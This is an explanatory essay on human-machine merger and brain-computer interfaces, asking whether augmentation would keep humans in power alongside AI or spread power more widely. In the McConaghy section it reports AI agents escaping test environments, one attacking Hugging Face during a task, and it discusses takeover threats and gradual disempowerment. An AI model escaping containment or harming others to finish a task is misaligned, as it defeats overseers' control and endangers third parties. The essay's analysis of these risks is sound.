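# Human-machine merger and power: would augmentation change who rules?

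## What human-machine merger means, and what kinds of power are at issue

Human-machine merger means coupling a human mind with machines so closely that the two act as one agent. The term covers a range from a person who can hardly work without a chatbot to a mind that runs entirely on a computer. Most public discussion concerns the middle of that range, especially brain-computer interfaces (BCIs), devices that link a brain to a computer by reading brain signals, stimulating the brain, or both. Doctors and engineers develop BCIs mainly for people with paralysis or blindness, but some technologists hope for much more. Elon Musk, who founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016, thinks humans and machines will become one, according to *The Merge*, Vance's magazine profile of the first person to receive a Neuralink implant. Sam Altman, who runs the AI company OpenAI, argued for merging in a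 2017 essay.

Musk's reason for merging with AI has a lot to do with power. *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025) reconstructs his argument as the claim that AI keeps improving and will make humans obsolete unless they radically augment themselves by merging with it. Augmentation means raising a person's abilities above what they would otherwise be. Whether merging would leave people in charge depends on which kind of merger is meant, and on whose power over whom is at issue.

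### From phones to uploads

The loosest kind of merger is already widespread. People rely on phones and chatbots for memory, directions and advice, and Erler and Müller treat "AI advisors", such as voice assistants or software that helps doctors reach a diagnosis, as the next step. They call this intellectual augmentation, but hesitate to call it enhancement of the person. A calculator helps its user get the right answer without making them better at arithmetic, and they may even get slightly worse from lack of practice. This distinction matters less for questions of power, since a general can win by following software's advice without becoming a better strategist.

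Interfaces that only read the brain also exist, and one of them is on sale. Electrodes pick up the electrical activity of neurons, and software decodes it into commands for a cursor or a prosthetic limb. A research consortium called BrainGate built one of the first in the early 2000s. In March 2026 China approved an implant from the Shanghai company Neuracle, the first anywhere to win commercial approval, according to Scientific American's *China just approved its first brain implant for commercial use*. The coin-sized device sits on the brain's outer membrane and controls a robotic glove. It is available only to people with spinal cord injuries who still have some use of their upper arms. *China's BCI Tech Steps Out of the Lab* (王, 2026) dates the first commercial operation to July 13, at Huashan Hospital in Shanghai.

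Neuralink's implant goes deeper, with flexible threads that a robot inserts into the brain itself. More than 30 people have taken part in the company's studies, and in November 2026 it announced US permission for a pivotal trial, a late-stage study that could support an application to sell the implant. Silverman, in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, stresses that permission for a trial is not approval of the implant. Scientific American describes use by healthy people as "farther off". Other devices read the brain without surgery. Some Chinese schools have tried a headband that records brain waves through the scalp to show teachers how attentive each pupil is, although Erler and Müller report doubts about whether such headsets measure attention reliably.

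Devices can also send signals from machine to brain, though mostly in crude ways. Stimulators that calm the tremor of Parkinson's disease have been in clinical use for decades, but their pulses carry no message. Some deaf people have an implant that passes sound signals to the brainstem. Implants that send images to the brain exist only in trials. In October 2026 a Chicago hospital announced that a third blind patient had received a wireless implant in the visual cortex, with 544 electrodes. According to Laws (2026), in *Scientists test brain implant that could help people with total blindness see*, the developers compare the result to seeing the world through the holes of a kitchen colander. It will not show users a face or replace a cane. Neuralink's rival device, Blindsight, had not yet been implanted in a person on December 3, 2026, when Musk called the first operation imminent, according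 to zhangguanghua (2026), in *Elon Musk Says First Neuralink Blindsight Implant Is Coming Soon*. A vision implant from the company Science Corp won clearance for sale in Europe in July, as Landymore (2026) reported in *Eye Implant That Restores Vision to the Blind Cleared for Sale*, but it sits in the eye, not the brain.

Another form of merger is AI that acts as part of a person's own thinking. Whether this exists in late 2026 depends on what counts as part of a mind. According to the extended mind thesis, an object outside the skull can qualify. Andy Clark, one of the philosophers who proposed the thesis, set conditions, which Erler and Müller list: the resource must be reliably available and regularly used, its user must endorse what it supplies more or less automatically, and the information must be easy to access when needed. None of these conditions requires surgery. Erler and Müller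 imagine a man called Theodore who carries a moral advisor on his phone and always takes its advice without hesitation. By Clark's test, the advisor's reasoning counts as Theodore's own. Erler and Müller call the thesis controversial and prefer not to rely on it. Anyone who accepts it should probably concede that some heavy chatbot users have already merged with AI. If merger instead requires an AI model wired into the brain, with its output arriving as thought, nobody has merged yet, and Erler and Müller note that Musk has left the details of how to get there unclear.

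Uploading, the closest form of merger, does not exist. It means running a functional copy of a person's mind on a computer, and researchers usually call it whole brain emulation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation only has to produce the same outputs as the original, while an emulation has to produce them by the same internal causes. The report's example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may copy the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary doesn't mention, it will most likely produce a plausible but invented answer. An emulation would either recall the memory or fail to recall it.

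The field is far from meeting that standard. When Zanichelli and colleagues wrote, no method had recorded the individual signals of more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. The largest wiring map, according to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*, covers the brain and central nervous system of a male fruit fly, and nobody yet knows how to work out what a brain does from its wiring alone. Phrases like "digital twin" can mislead. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people. Such imaging cannot resolve single neurons, so even complete success would produce a simulation of human brain activity rather than a copy of any person.

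This ordering reflects how tightly mind and machine are joined, not how much anyone gains. A healthy office worker with a good chatbot has very likely gained more ability than the patient with the colander view has regained.

### Power over whom

Power here means the ability to get one's way over others and to set the terms on which they live. Skill alone doesn't confer it. The chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 without gaining any control over people, while a border guard of ordinary talents can turn a family back. Wealth is closer to power because it often buys some, but a millionaire whose ruler can confiscate everything tomorrow has little. So evidence that implants make people sharper or richer wouldn't be enough to show that they change who rules. We would also need to know how the enhanced people come to command the rest, perhaps through better jobs, armies, or ownership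 of the companies that everyone else depends on.

Writers on merger ask about power in three senses and often don't distinguish them. Musk's argument is about whether people will keep control of machines that outthink them. A second question is how power would be divided among humans. Erler and Müller treat this as a matter of fairness, and worry that people who cannot afford the devices will lose out in their careers and health. The third question is how power would be divided between a device's user and whoever supplies or governs it. A company can program an advisor to nudge customers toward whatever suits its business partners, and an employer can make staff wear headsets that track their focus. If an interface stimulates the brain as well as reading it, an intruder could take control of the signals it sends there. Governments also have power here, because they approve devices and pay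 for them. China's health insurance authority gave the Neuracle implant a reimbursement code within 48 hours of its clearance. Platt (2026), in *Government Strategy Is Shaping the Global Brain-Computer Interface Race*, counts this among the signs that interfaces have become a matter of state strategy.

Merger could turn out well on one of these questions and terribly on another. If it works as Musk hopes and merged people keep AI in check, humanity will hold power over its machines, but in practice that power may belong to a few thousand people with implants. If every citizen instead gets the same implant for free, the users will be each other's equals, but they will all depend on one firm or ministry. Humans stay in control in both cases, so a citizen who knows only this still knows almost nothing about who controls her.

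Closer coupling also gives a machine's makers more influence over its user. Clark's test for whether a device belongs to the mind includes automatic endorsement, which means the user accepts what it supplies without checking. If Theodore accepts his advisor's output this way, the habit that makes the advisor part of him also gives the people who built it a large say in what he does. He could keep his independence by weighing the advice and sometimes overriding it, as Erler and Müller recommend, but on Clark's test the advisor would then be more like a tool, and Theodore would be less merged than before. Perhaps unchecked reliance is acceptable if the supplier is trustworthy enough, since people rely on their own memories without checking them too, but Theodore's independence would then depend on the supplier.

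### The parties to the dispute

Transhumanism is the view that people should be free, and helped, to exceed present human limits through technology. According to Bostrom and Roache (2008), in *Ethical Issues in Human Enhancement*, transhumanists want to develop enhancements for the same reasons that anyone wants to develop medical treatments. The biologist Julian Huxley, who was also a eugenicist, coined the word in 1957. The movement took shape in California in the 1980s, among futurists and enthusiasts for space travel and for freezing the dead, as Farman (2022) recounts in *Transhumanism*. Transhumanists disagree about politics, so you can infer little from the label about who they think should hold power once people are enhanced. Farman finds that a strong anti-government, free-market tendency is dominant in Silicon Valley, but that there is also a socially progressive wing, whose best-known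 advocate is the sociologist James Hughes.

Bioconservatism is opposition to radical augmentation on the ground that it endangers human nature, dignity or equality. The name comes from its opponents. Bostrom and Roache apply it to anyone who approves of therapy but objects to enhancement, and give the bioethicist Leon Kass as an example. Bostrom had co-founded the World Transhumanist Association ten years before they wrote. They also criticize the position's weak point, the line between therapy and enhancement. If a neurological disease reduces a woman's exceptional intelligence to merely above average, curing her is therapy, though it leaves her far ahead of nearly everyone. Raising a healthy man's intelligence from well below average to slightly below it counts as enhancement. It is hard to see why only the second should be objectionable.

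Critical posthumanism is scholarship that questions the idea of "the human", above all whom that idea has left out. As the anthropologist Farman summarises the charge, European humanists defined the human as the creature with reason. Their societies then barred women from politics as deficient in reason, and treated African and Indigenous people as outside the definition altogether, open to enslavement and extermination. A scholar in this tradition who hears that "humans" should merge with machines will want to know which humans. Critical posthumanists use "posthuman" to express their view that the category of the human was never sound. Transhumanists, whose position some analysts dismiss as humanism on steroids, use the same word for a future being with greater powers.

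### What carries over from genes and drugs

Much of the philosophical work on augmentation concerns drugs, surgery and genes rather than computers, and is called "human enhancement". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015) gives the standard meaning as biomedical interventions that improve human form or functioning beyond what health requires. This mostly excludes external tools. Bostrom and Roache show why philosophers wanted such a limit and why it is awkward. Laser eye surgery is plainly an intervention in the body. Contact lenses are less clearly one, and then come glasses, software that enlarges text, and a personal assistant who handles the paperwork. Without a rule that the change be "internal", every technology would count as an enhancement, but nobody has a very good account of what counts as internal.

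The older debate is still the right place to start, because its central arguments about power apply whatever the means of enhancement. If a cleverer minority would come to dominate everyone else, it hardly matters whether the cleverness came from an embryo clinic or a chip. The argument about pressure to keep up with enhanced rivals also applies to both. The debate follows a history of twentieth-century eugenics, whose proponents tried to "improve" the population by controlling who had children. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that the memory of eugenics tends to put the burden of proof on enhancement's advocates.

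That literature's lesson that enhancement lies in how a technology is used applies almost unchanged to implants. Ankle surgery can repair a cyclist's injury or give a healthy cyclist an edge, and developers of even the strangest enhancement can nearly always point to some patient who needs it. Nor is it obvious that a treatment should stop at normal ability, or that engineers should make powered wheelchairs slow down at the distance where a walker would tire. An interface that regulators approve for paralysis could therefore reach healthy users without anyone having decided in favour of enhancement.

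Implants differ from genetic changes and drugs in how much control others keep over the user afterward. A genetic change made in an embryo lasts for life, and the clinic that made it has no further hold on the person. A drug wears off, so its user needs a steady supply, but nobody can alter a dose already taken. An implant creates a similar dependence because it needs upkeep, and its maker can go bankrupt. Scientific American notes that implants can shift in the brain or cause scar tissue that degrades their signals. An implant can also be controlled remotely. Its software can change overnight, and its maker can switch it off.

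People can keep an ability they gained through an implant after the device is removed. Fudan University's *World's First BCI for Hand Movement Approved in China* (2026) describes a man who could not grasp objects after a car accident. He received the Neuracle implant in November 2024, trained with it for at least six hours a day, and could still write his name after its removal, steadying one hand with the other. The account comes from the university whose hospital led the trial, and it concerns rehabilitation, where the device helps retrain a damaged nervous system. An implant that moves a cursor, by contrast, helps only while it is working.

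Children can inherit changes to the germ line (eggs, sperm or early embryos), but not implants. This is why people debating genetic enhancement could imagine an upper class that reproduces itself biologically, whereas a class built on devices would have to buy them again for every generation. That is somewhat reassuring, though rich families have always managed to pass down advantages without genetics. Adults can also receive devices, so an advantage could appear within years, while an edited embryo takes decades to grow up. And because devices are reversible, unlike inherited genes, a society that comes to regret them can take them back, but a government can also take one from a wearer it dislikes.

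## The case for merging so that humans keep power alongside AI

People who want to merge with AI for the sake of power mostly believe that AI will overtake humans whatever anyone does. Sam Altman gave the best-known version of the argument in *The Merge* (2017), a short blog post. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Superhuman AI is coming. Scientific advances eventually happen unless the laws of physics prevent them, so people will build something smarter than themselves unless they destroy themselves first.
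2. If two species both want to be the dominant one, and only one can be, they will come into conflict.
3. So the best hope is a single team whose members all care about each other's well-being, and merging is how people and AI could form one.

If people fail to merge, Altman expects them to serve as "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade into a side branch of evolution. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's operating system and then stops running. Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* quotes him telling The New Yorker in 2016 that in any future without a merge, "we enslave the AI or it enslaves us".

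The first step of Altman's argument looks stronger now than it did in 2017. AI has since proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, and Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, describes the maths world as in disarray over it. But the argument depends on AI being impossible to hold back, not just very capable, and Altman no longer seems to believe that it is.

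The second step depends heavily on its "if". A struggle for dominance arises because both sides want to dominate, not because they belong to different species. Humans have fought each other throughout their history, while dogs have never tried to take over. An AI without that desire isn't a rival, so nobody needs to merge with it to be safe, and an AI that has the desire is still a rival when someone wires it to a brain.

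Altman's examples of merging are also odd for someone worried about losing power, because they suggest that merging began with people losing some control. He thinks the merge had already begun by 2017, because phones direct what people do, social media feeds determine how they feel and search engines determine what they think. He admits that he became extremely addicted to the internet himself and found the algorithms very hard to resist.

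### Musk, Kurzweil, McConaghy and Ball

Elon Musk wants to stop AI from becoming a separate party. In 2017, he wrote that his aspiration for Neuralink was "to avoid AI becoming other" (Shen, 2017, *Elon Musk Invented Neuralink Because He's Worried About a Terminator-Style Attack*). In an interview covered in Axios' *Elon Musk*, he pointed out that when Homo sapiens became much smarter than other primates, it pushed them into small habitats and zoos. He thinks AI could do the same to people.

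Musk also describes how a merged mind would work, in remarks collected by organism.earth. He says the human brain already has two layers. The limbic system supplies drives and emotions, while the cortex does the thinking and spends most of its computing power on keeping the limbic system happy. AI would be a third layer on top. He argues that anyone who wanted superhuman cognition could have it, and that if billions of people took it up, the future would be "the sum of human will".

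Musk was still making the case in 2026. In April he testified in court that AI safety was Neuralink's primary long-term objective, according to AIChief's *Neuralink's Long-Term Goal*. In September he told Chinese state television that people communicate too slowly even for a friendly AI, and that anything that speeds them up will improve alignment, the fit between what AI does and what people want. He also admitted that current devices fall far short of the speed he has in mind, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克：下一个10年押注人类带宽* (2026).

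It is unclear whether Musk still expects the plan to work. In July he said that humans would no longer be in control in ten years, according to The Economist's *Elon Musk on AI* (2026). By October he was suggesting that humanity might count it as a success to have started a superintelligence that spreads beyond Earth, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026). He had previously used the headline's phrase "biological bootloader" to describe the danger. Perhaps he thinks merged people will be among those in control and doesn't call them humans, but that would be a strange way to describe a plan for keeping humans in charge.

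Ray Kurzweil, the futurist who did most to popularise the idea of a technological "singularity", does not see AI as a second species. AI "did not come from Mars", he says in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026). People made it to expand how they think, as humans have always done. Counting AI as part of humanity removes the conflict between them, but people don't necessarily control what they make. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Kurzweil's 2005 book put human-level AI at around 2029 and the merger at around 2045. Something other than merging would have to keep people in charge during the sixteen years in between.

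Trent McConaghy, a technology entrepreneur, argues for merging by elimination. In his undated slides, *Artificial Superintelligence and Brain-Computer Interfaces*, he rejects each of the other ways of dealing with superintelligent AI in a line or so. He says we can't keep it in a cage and unplug it, because something that smart will have spread itself across many machines, and a more elaborate cage would fail because humans are gullible. He also argues that AI development can't be slowed, and that adding safety rules to a finished AI leads to endless jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules). His remaining option is a "competitive substrate", meaning hardware for human minds that is as good as the AI's. He calls the programme "bci/acc", for accelerating brain-computer interfaces.

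McConaghy expects the merger to start with consumer products. People will send silent messages through smart glasses and record everything they see so they can recall it later. Then they will want more performance than a device outside the skull can give, and if Western governments forbid implants, smaller, more ambitious countries will allow them. He predicts that each user will end up with a silicon "co-brain" that has at least 100 times the storage and computing power of the biological one.

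McConaghy's argument works by elimination, and events in 2026 have weakened at least two of its eliminations. In July an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of its test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that OpenAI was still able to shut it down. OpenAI also says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped a sealed test environment, at what it calls a real competitive cost. The claim that there are "no actual brakes" is therefore too strong, although a company that pauses voluntarily can also choose not to, and a true superintelligence, which is the subject of McConaghy's argument, might be much harder to shut down.

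Dean Ball, who writes on technology policy, made a more political case in *Humanity's Next Leap*, an early 2024 essay in Hyperdimensional. He expects everyone to have the equivalent of a company of AI workers, first ten of them, then a thousand and more. He thinks people won't be able to follow what these systems are doing with each other, and that augmenting our brains is "likely the only way" to keep up. He has modest equipment in mind, such as headphones that read brain activity, and allows that a breakthrough in interface design might be enough. He doubts that governments could impose hard limits on AI without unprecedented surveillance and a willingness to use violence anywhere in the world to police software. Ball is less confident than McConaghy that merging will work, but he argues that humans may well lose their primacy if they don't try.

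### Altman's change of emphasis

Altman returned to the subject in June 2025 in *The Gentle Singularity*, but merging has a much smaller role there. He writes that "the merge happens slowly", and that at least some people will probably decide to "plug in" while many others live much as before. His plan for a good outcome is to solve the alignment problem first and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available, and merging isn't part of it. He also says high-bandwidth brain interfaces might follow a breakthrough in materials science, in a decade when AI is speeding up research. If superintelligence helps develop those interfaces, they will arrive too late to make that superintelligence safe.

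The people building such interfaces don't promise quick results either. Alex Blania co-founded the interface company Merge Labs with Altman, and OpenAI has invested in it. He says in Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* that the work "will probably take many years". He calls such a device as important as human-level AI because it would let people imagine and understand more, but he doesn't mention avoiding a conflict.

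In 2026 Altman moved further from his old essay. On May 1 he wrote that OpenAI wants to build tools to augment people, "not entities to replace them". Torres (2026), in *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun*, does not believe this reassurance. On November 30 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control of its future. A week later, on a podcast, Altman said he was not very confident that things would go well for people if AI improved itself without limits. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*, reports that he called his support for a cap a regretful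 conclusion, since he is an accelerationist by nature.

This doesn't fit well with the 2017 essay. Back then he thought the process "probably cannot be stopped", and now he wants AI companies to agree on where to stop it, at least for a while. The old essay did end by calling for worldwide coordination, so he can claim some continuity. His aim has changed too. "One team" was a way of avoiding conflict, but a team can be harmonious while one member makes all the decisions, just as a small child with loving parents is safe but not in charge. The November post addresses this problem directly, stating that even if AI is perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

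Altman's new position still treats augmentation as a reason to relax the limits, which he says can rise "as human capabilities grow", according to Landymore. He hasn't dropped the larger ambition either. In 2026 he told The New Yorker that winning would mean that "people crazy uplevel", as quoted by Truthdig.

### Sharing a brain without sharing aims

A team whose members all care about each other is roughly what AI researchers mean by alignment, with the added requirement that the humans care too. So Altman's third step assumes a solution to the problem that merging was supposed to help with. Engineers who know how to make AI care about people can do it without connecting the AI to a brain. If they don't know how, the connection gives an AI with the wrong aims much better access to a person than a chat window would.

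Musk's picture of the brain offers a possible reply. The cortex is far more intelligent than the limbic system and works for it anyway, which is a good reason to reject the view that the smarter party always ends up in charge. But the AI layer lacks most of what keeps the cortex working for the limbic system. The cortex and limbic system grow from the same genes, share one blood supply and die together, and the cortex can't move to a different limbic system. A company trains the AI layer, runs it on computers somewhere else, and can copy it or attach it to another customer.

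A recent graduate writing as Strad on the Effective Altruism Forum suggests that if AI becomes part of people, its objectives may be tied to theirs more strongly than programming could tie them. Strad calls this an intuition and also asks whether being connected to a superintelligence would give anyone full control of it. The intuition seems most plausible if the AI learns all its aims, over years, from the person it is attached to. Nobody in this debate has explained how to build such an AI, and today's models are trained before users receive them.

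Musk's claim that faster communication helps has some merit. People are bad at saying what they want, and Ball imagines a system with enough brain data to put a user's wishes into words better than the user could, which would make misunderstandings rarer. But an AI can understand someone very well and still not act in their interest. *The Gentle Singularity* gives the example of social media feeds, whose algorithms "clearly understand your short-term preferences" and use them to keep you scrolling against your long-term ones. Altman cited feeds in 2017 as evidence that the merge had begun, and in 2025 as an example of misaligned AI. Both descriptions seem right, which is a reason to doubt that merging would produce alignment by itself.

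### Those who do not merge

Even if the aims problem is solved and some people merge successfully, everyone else is still in the position that worried Musk. His comparison with gorillas applies to any group that is much less intelligent than another, whether the more intelligent group is made up of AIs or merged humans. The opening sentence of Altman's 2017 essay lists "a genetically enhanced species" alongside AI as something that might surpass humans. By that reasoning, merged people would be another dominant species, and those who hadn't merged would need to make peace with them too.

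Musk says, with the qualifier "in theory", that anyone who wants to merge will be able to, and that money will be no obstacle because people would be able to earn so much more afterwards. Ball regards the freedom not to merge as a basic liberty. His greatest worry is that staying unmerged may not be possible, since the merged are likely to outcompete everyone else, "perhaps comically so". Although he believes in limited government, he concludes that governments will probably have to protect those who opt out. He doesn't say who would be running those governments by then. If merged people were, everyone else would keep that freedom only as long as the merged chose to respect it.

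Merging also does nothing about the AIs that nobody has merged with. A company that can run a model as the third layer of someone's mind can presumably run the same model independently of any person. One superhuman system with its own goal of domination would bring back the conflict that the single team was meant to end. Merged people might be better than ordinary people at fighting such a system, and protecting the unmerged, as an army protects civilians, is probably the most they could do for them. But civilians have some influence over their armies because they pay the soldiers and supply the recruits, and it is unclear what influence the unmerged would have over merged people.

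### Would the human part keep deciding?

A merged person also has to compete with other merged people and with AI on its own. Musk says that for an AI, communicating with a person is like a person talking to a tree. Imagine two merged investors whose AI layers are equally good. One approves every trade and the other lets the AI trade freely, so the second makes more money. The first then has to loosen control or lose her clients. She gives up power a little at a time, for good reasons, until her biological part approves whatever it is shown or is no longer consulted. Some AI researchers call this gradual disempowerment, and merging doesn't obviously protect anyone from it. Merging may even make the process harder to notice, because the decisions would still feel like her own.

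Chess has already gone through something similar. For some years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, a strong player working with a program could do better than the program alone. Programs are now so good that a human who overrules one usually picks a worse move.

McConaghy's slides contain the most detailed plan here for keeping humans competitive. McConaghy predicts the same course for merged minds and treats it as good news. At first the silicon part is much weaker than the biological part, because so little information can pass between them. As the connection improves, the silicon catches up and then becomes far more powerful. Finally, the market and the fear of AI push people from a mixture of biology and silicon to a "pure silicon stack", which leaves no biological human.

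One reply is that a slow party can govern a fast one. Shareholders know little about what happens in their company from week to week, but they can still sack the chief executive. A merged person might likewise leave nearly every decision to the AI and still set the goals. Most power over skilled people works this way today. But shareholders rely on auditors, courts and rival candidates for the job, and their control weakens when they can't tell good management from bad. Those supports would help an unmerged person govern an AI just as much as they would help a merged person, so the reply supports keeping AI separate at least as strongly as it supports merging.

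Another reply is that the human part brings something the AI lacks. Ball suggests tacit knowledge, which people use all the time but can't write down, and thinks that fusing with people might let AI systems draw on it. That would make people valuable partners for a time. But an interface that lets an AI use someone's tacit knowledge may also let it learn that knowledge, and then it could manage without the person.

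A law could require a human to approve important decisions, but every country would have to enforce it against companies and armies that would gain by cheating. Supporters of merging call this kind of worldwide agreement hopeless when someone proposes it for slowing AI down.

### Whether the person survives

McConaghy answers the worry about pure silicon with the line "it's all still you" on one slide. If the silicon part is as much the person as the brain was, nobody is displaced when it takes over, because the person has moved from the brain to the silicon. Whether this is true depends on what makes someone the same person over time.

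The philosopher Susan Schneider thinks that advocates of merging have been careless about whether a person would survive it. She isn't hostile to enhancement. In *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?*, Horgan asks her why she calls herself a transhumanist when she doubts that uploading leads to immortality. In *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (Nautilus, 2019), she sets out the main theories of what a person is. One holds that you are essentially your memories and psychological make-up, so you could in principle move to silicon. Another holds that you are essentially your brain and body, so replacing them would end your life, however good the replacement. A third holds that there is no self, so there is nobody to survive or fail to survive, though someone who accepts this view might still welcome a superintelligent successor.

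Many transhumanists hold a version of the first theory that Schneider calls patternism, the view that you are the program your brain runs. Kurzweil compares himself to the pattern that water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream, which lasts for years while the water changes every millisecond. Schneider objects with a story from Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake Sullivan has an inoperable brain tumour and pays a company to scan his mind into an android. He expects to wake up in the new body, but he gets out of the scanner in the old one, still dying, while the android leaves to live his life. Both have Jake's pattern, but they can't both be Jake, so having the pattern can't be enough to make someone the same person.

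The story is also about power, although Schneider doesn't use it that way. Under the contract, the android gets Jake's possessions and legal identity, and the original Jake lives out his days in a colony on the moon. If merging means uploading, people who merge to keep power may instead hand it to someone else.

The best response is to merge gradually. If a person adds silicon a little at a time and never leaves a second copy behind, there is no duplicate to compete with. Their path through space and time is also unbroken, a condition Schneider considers adding to patternism. This answers the case of Jake well, but it doesn't settle the matter. Schneider also warns that after too many changes the person who remains may not be you, and that chips may turn out not to support consciousness, in which case a gradual merger would slowly kill the person without anyone noticing. In the last step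 of McConaghy's sequence, the biological brain does perhaps one percent of the thinking, and its owner switches it off. To a patternist she has lost very little, but if she is essentially her brain, she has died, because the silicon doing the other ninety-nine percent was never her.

Anyone who wants to keep power personally should care a great deal about whether a person survives merging with AI. Someone who mainly wants human values to have a future may care less, since people have always had to leave the world to successors. One commenter in a discussion of Schneider's argument, *Merging with AI would be suicide for the human mind*, says the second-best outcome, after staying alive, is to be dead while a superintelligent AI simulates his memories and personality. But if successors are acceptable, a separate AI with good values might do as well, and the case for merging is much weaker.

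Ball's headphones avoid these difficulties, since no theory of the self says that a person stops existing when they put on headphones, but they probably don't let anyone keep pace with a superintelligence. Merging more tightly would give people a better chance of keeping up, but it would also raise more doubt about whether they were still the same people. Supporters of merging would need to find a degree of merging that makes a person fast enough to matter and leaves them clearly the same person, and it isn't obvious that there is one.

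### AI as a tool, and slower AI

The two main alternatives to merging are keeping AI as a tool and developing it more slowly. Keeping it as a tool means building systems that do what people ask and have no goals of their own, so that Altman's conflict never starts. This raises no questions about personal identity, and people who dislike implants lose nothing. But it requires solving much of the alignment problem, and the Hugging Face incident shows that this is far from done. The agent attacked another company while trying to complete a task that people had given it. Competition also threatens this approach, because a firm that lets its tools act without waiting for approval will often beat one that doesn't. Merging faces both of these problems, as well as others that keeping AI as a tool avoids.

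AI companies now ask for slower development, which used to be a fringe demand. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for a "speed limit" on the same day that Altman and Brockman published their post. Landymore reports that Anthropic is delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks, and will wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. These delays are short, and Ball's warning about what it would take to enforce real limits everywhere still deserves an answer. OpenAI's proposal doesn't give one. Constantin notes that it doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

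If the interfaces are many years away and superhuman AI is close, merging needs a slowdown more than other plans do, because without one people will be unable to merge with AI on equal terms. Yet merging is usually offered as the alternative for people who think slowing down is impossible. Altman's current view, that limits come first and can loosen as people become more capable, therefore makes more sense than his old one. But it doesn't specify whose abilities should set the limit. If the limit rises with the abilities of the few thousand most augmented people, AI could stay within their understanding while being far beyond everyone else's.

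## The case that augmentation would spread power more widely

The egalitarian wing of transhumanism wants augmentation to reach everyone, not just a few thousand people. Its members argue that public institutions could use augmentation to narrow the gaps between people and make citizens better at governing themselves. James Hughes worked out the politics of this view. In *Citizen Cyborg* (2004), he asks which technologies a society should require, permit or forbid, and trusts democratic institutions to decide. He starts from the premise that people are generally happier with more control over their lives, and that technology and democracy are the two main ways to get it (quoted in *Technological progress, unemployment and universal basic income*, an interview with Hughes by Vilaça, Karasinski and Rueda Etxebarria, 2024).

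### Augmentation as a public service

In IEET's *Democratic Transhumanism 2.0* (2002), Hughes agrees with the economist Amartya Sen that people are free only if they have health care, education and some relief from inequality. A legal right to an implant is worth little to somebody who can't pay for the surgery. Hughes also sees implants as continuous with schooling. His manifesto *Humanism for Personhood* (2004) defends a right to enhance oneself by any means from exercise to cybernetic implants, and would judge a society's fairness by how widely it provides what people need to reach their potential.

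Hughes prefers programmes for everybody to programmes for only the poor. Americans get Medicare at 65 whatever their income, and he observes that Republicans struggle to get rid of it. Medicaid covers only poor people, so it has a small constituency and is easy to attack. Hughes was talking about welfare in general, but the same reasoning suggests that a programme giving everyone a basic device would last longer than a subsidy for those who can't afford one.

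But a programme can survive for decades without being generous. Hughes's own example is Britain's National Health Service, which voters defended against Margaret Thatcher and which he calls one of the most poorly funded health systems in the industrial world. A poorly funded service is still valuable for treating a broken leg, because a poor patient's leg heals no worse when rich patients have better hospitals. If implants make people more competitive, such a service does much less for equality, because people with a five-year-old public model may fall behind everyone who bought the current one.

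Hughes also wants to change who counts as a citizen. In a 2009 interview published by IEET, he says the definition will have to widen from "adult humans" to "competent persons" as enhanced animals and sentient machines join society. He fears a future in which some characteristics give you rights and others make you property, and wants to settle the principle of equal rights before such beings exist. CBC Network's hostile *Book Review Citizen Cyborg by James Hughes* (2005) argues that if personhood depends on mental capacity, whoever has the power to set the test decides who matters. The reviewer accepts that Hughes doesn't intend oppression.

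This is a good objection to the word "competent". Someone with advanced dementia is a citizen today without passing any test. Hughes wants his test to let more beings in, but a less friendly government could use it to exclude people. He could avoid most of the problem by keeping every human as a citizen and extending citizenship to other beings as well. He would then have to give up the idea that only personhood counts, but that seems worthwhile.

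### An unfair starting point

In *Enhancing Equality*, the philosopher Julian Savulescu argues that bioconservatives, who fear that enhancement will destroy equality, have confused how people are with how others should treat them. He says people have never been equal in strength, looks or intelligence, and the moral ideal of equality applies to them anyway. A caterer can divide a birthday cake equally among ten children however much they differ, and changing the children doesn't change what each of them ought to get. He dismisses the more practical fear, that enhanced people would treat others worse, as speculation without robust evidence.

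A caterer can divide a cake fairly among children partly because he isn't one of them. In politics, the people who decide how benefits are shared also receive a share, and enhanced people might well be among those deciding.

Savulescu's positive argument is stronger. People are born with very different abilities, through no merit or fault of their own, and these differences shape how their lives go. If we can cheaply improve the abilities of those born with less, fairness gives us a reason to do so. His standard is that as many people as possible should have a decent chance of a decent life, which the philosopher John Mackie called a "fair go".

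Savulescu illustrates the problem with a US government literacy survey of about 26,000 people, published in 1993. Twenty-two percent of adults could reliably do only tasks as simple as adding two entries on a bank deposit slip. Another 27 percent could find the difference in price between two show tickets but couldn't reliably work out a car's miles per gallon. The US Department of Education described both groups as below the level needed to fully exercise "the rights and responsibilities of citizenship". He therefore proposes raising the abilities of roughly the bottom half of the population. The survey is old, and it measured literacy, which depends heavily on schooling. Savulescu replies that a biological remedy can be the best one even when the cause is social.

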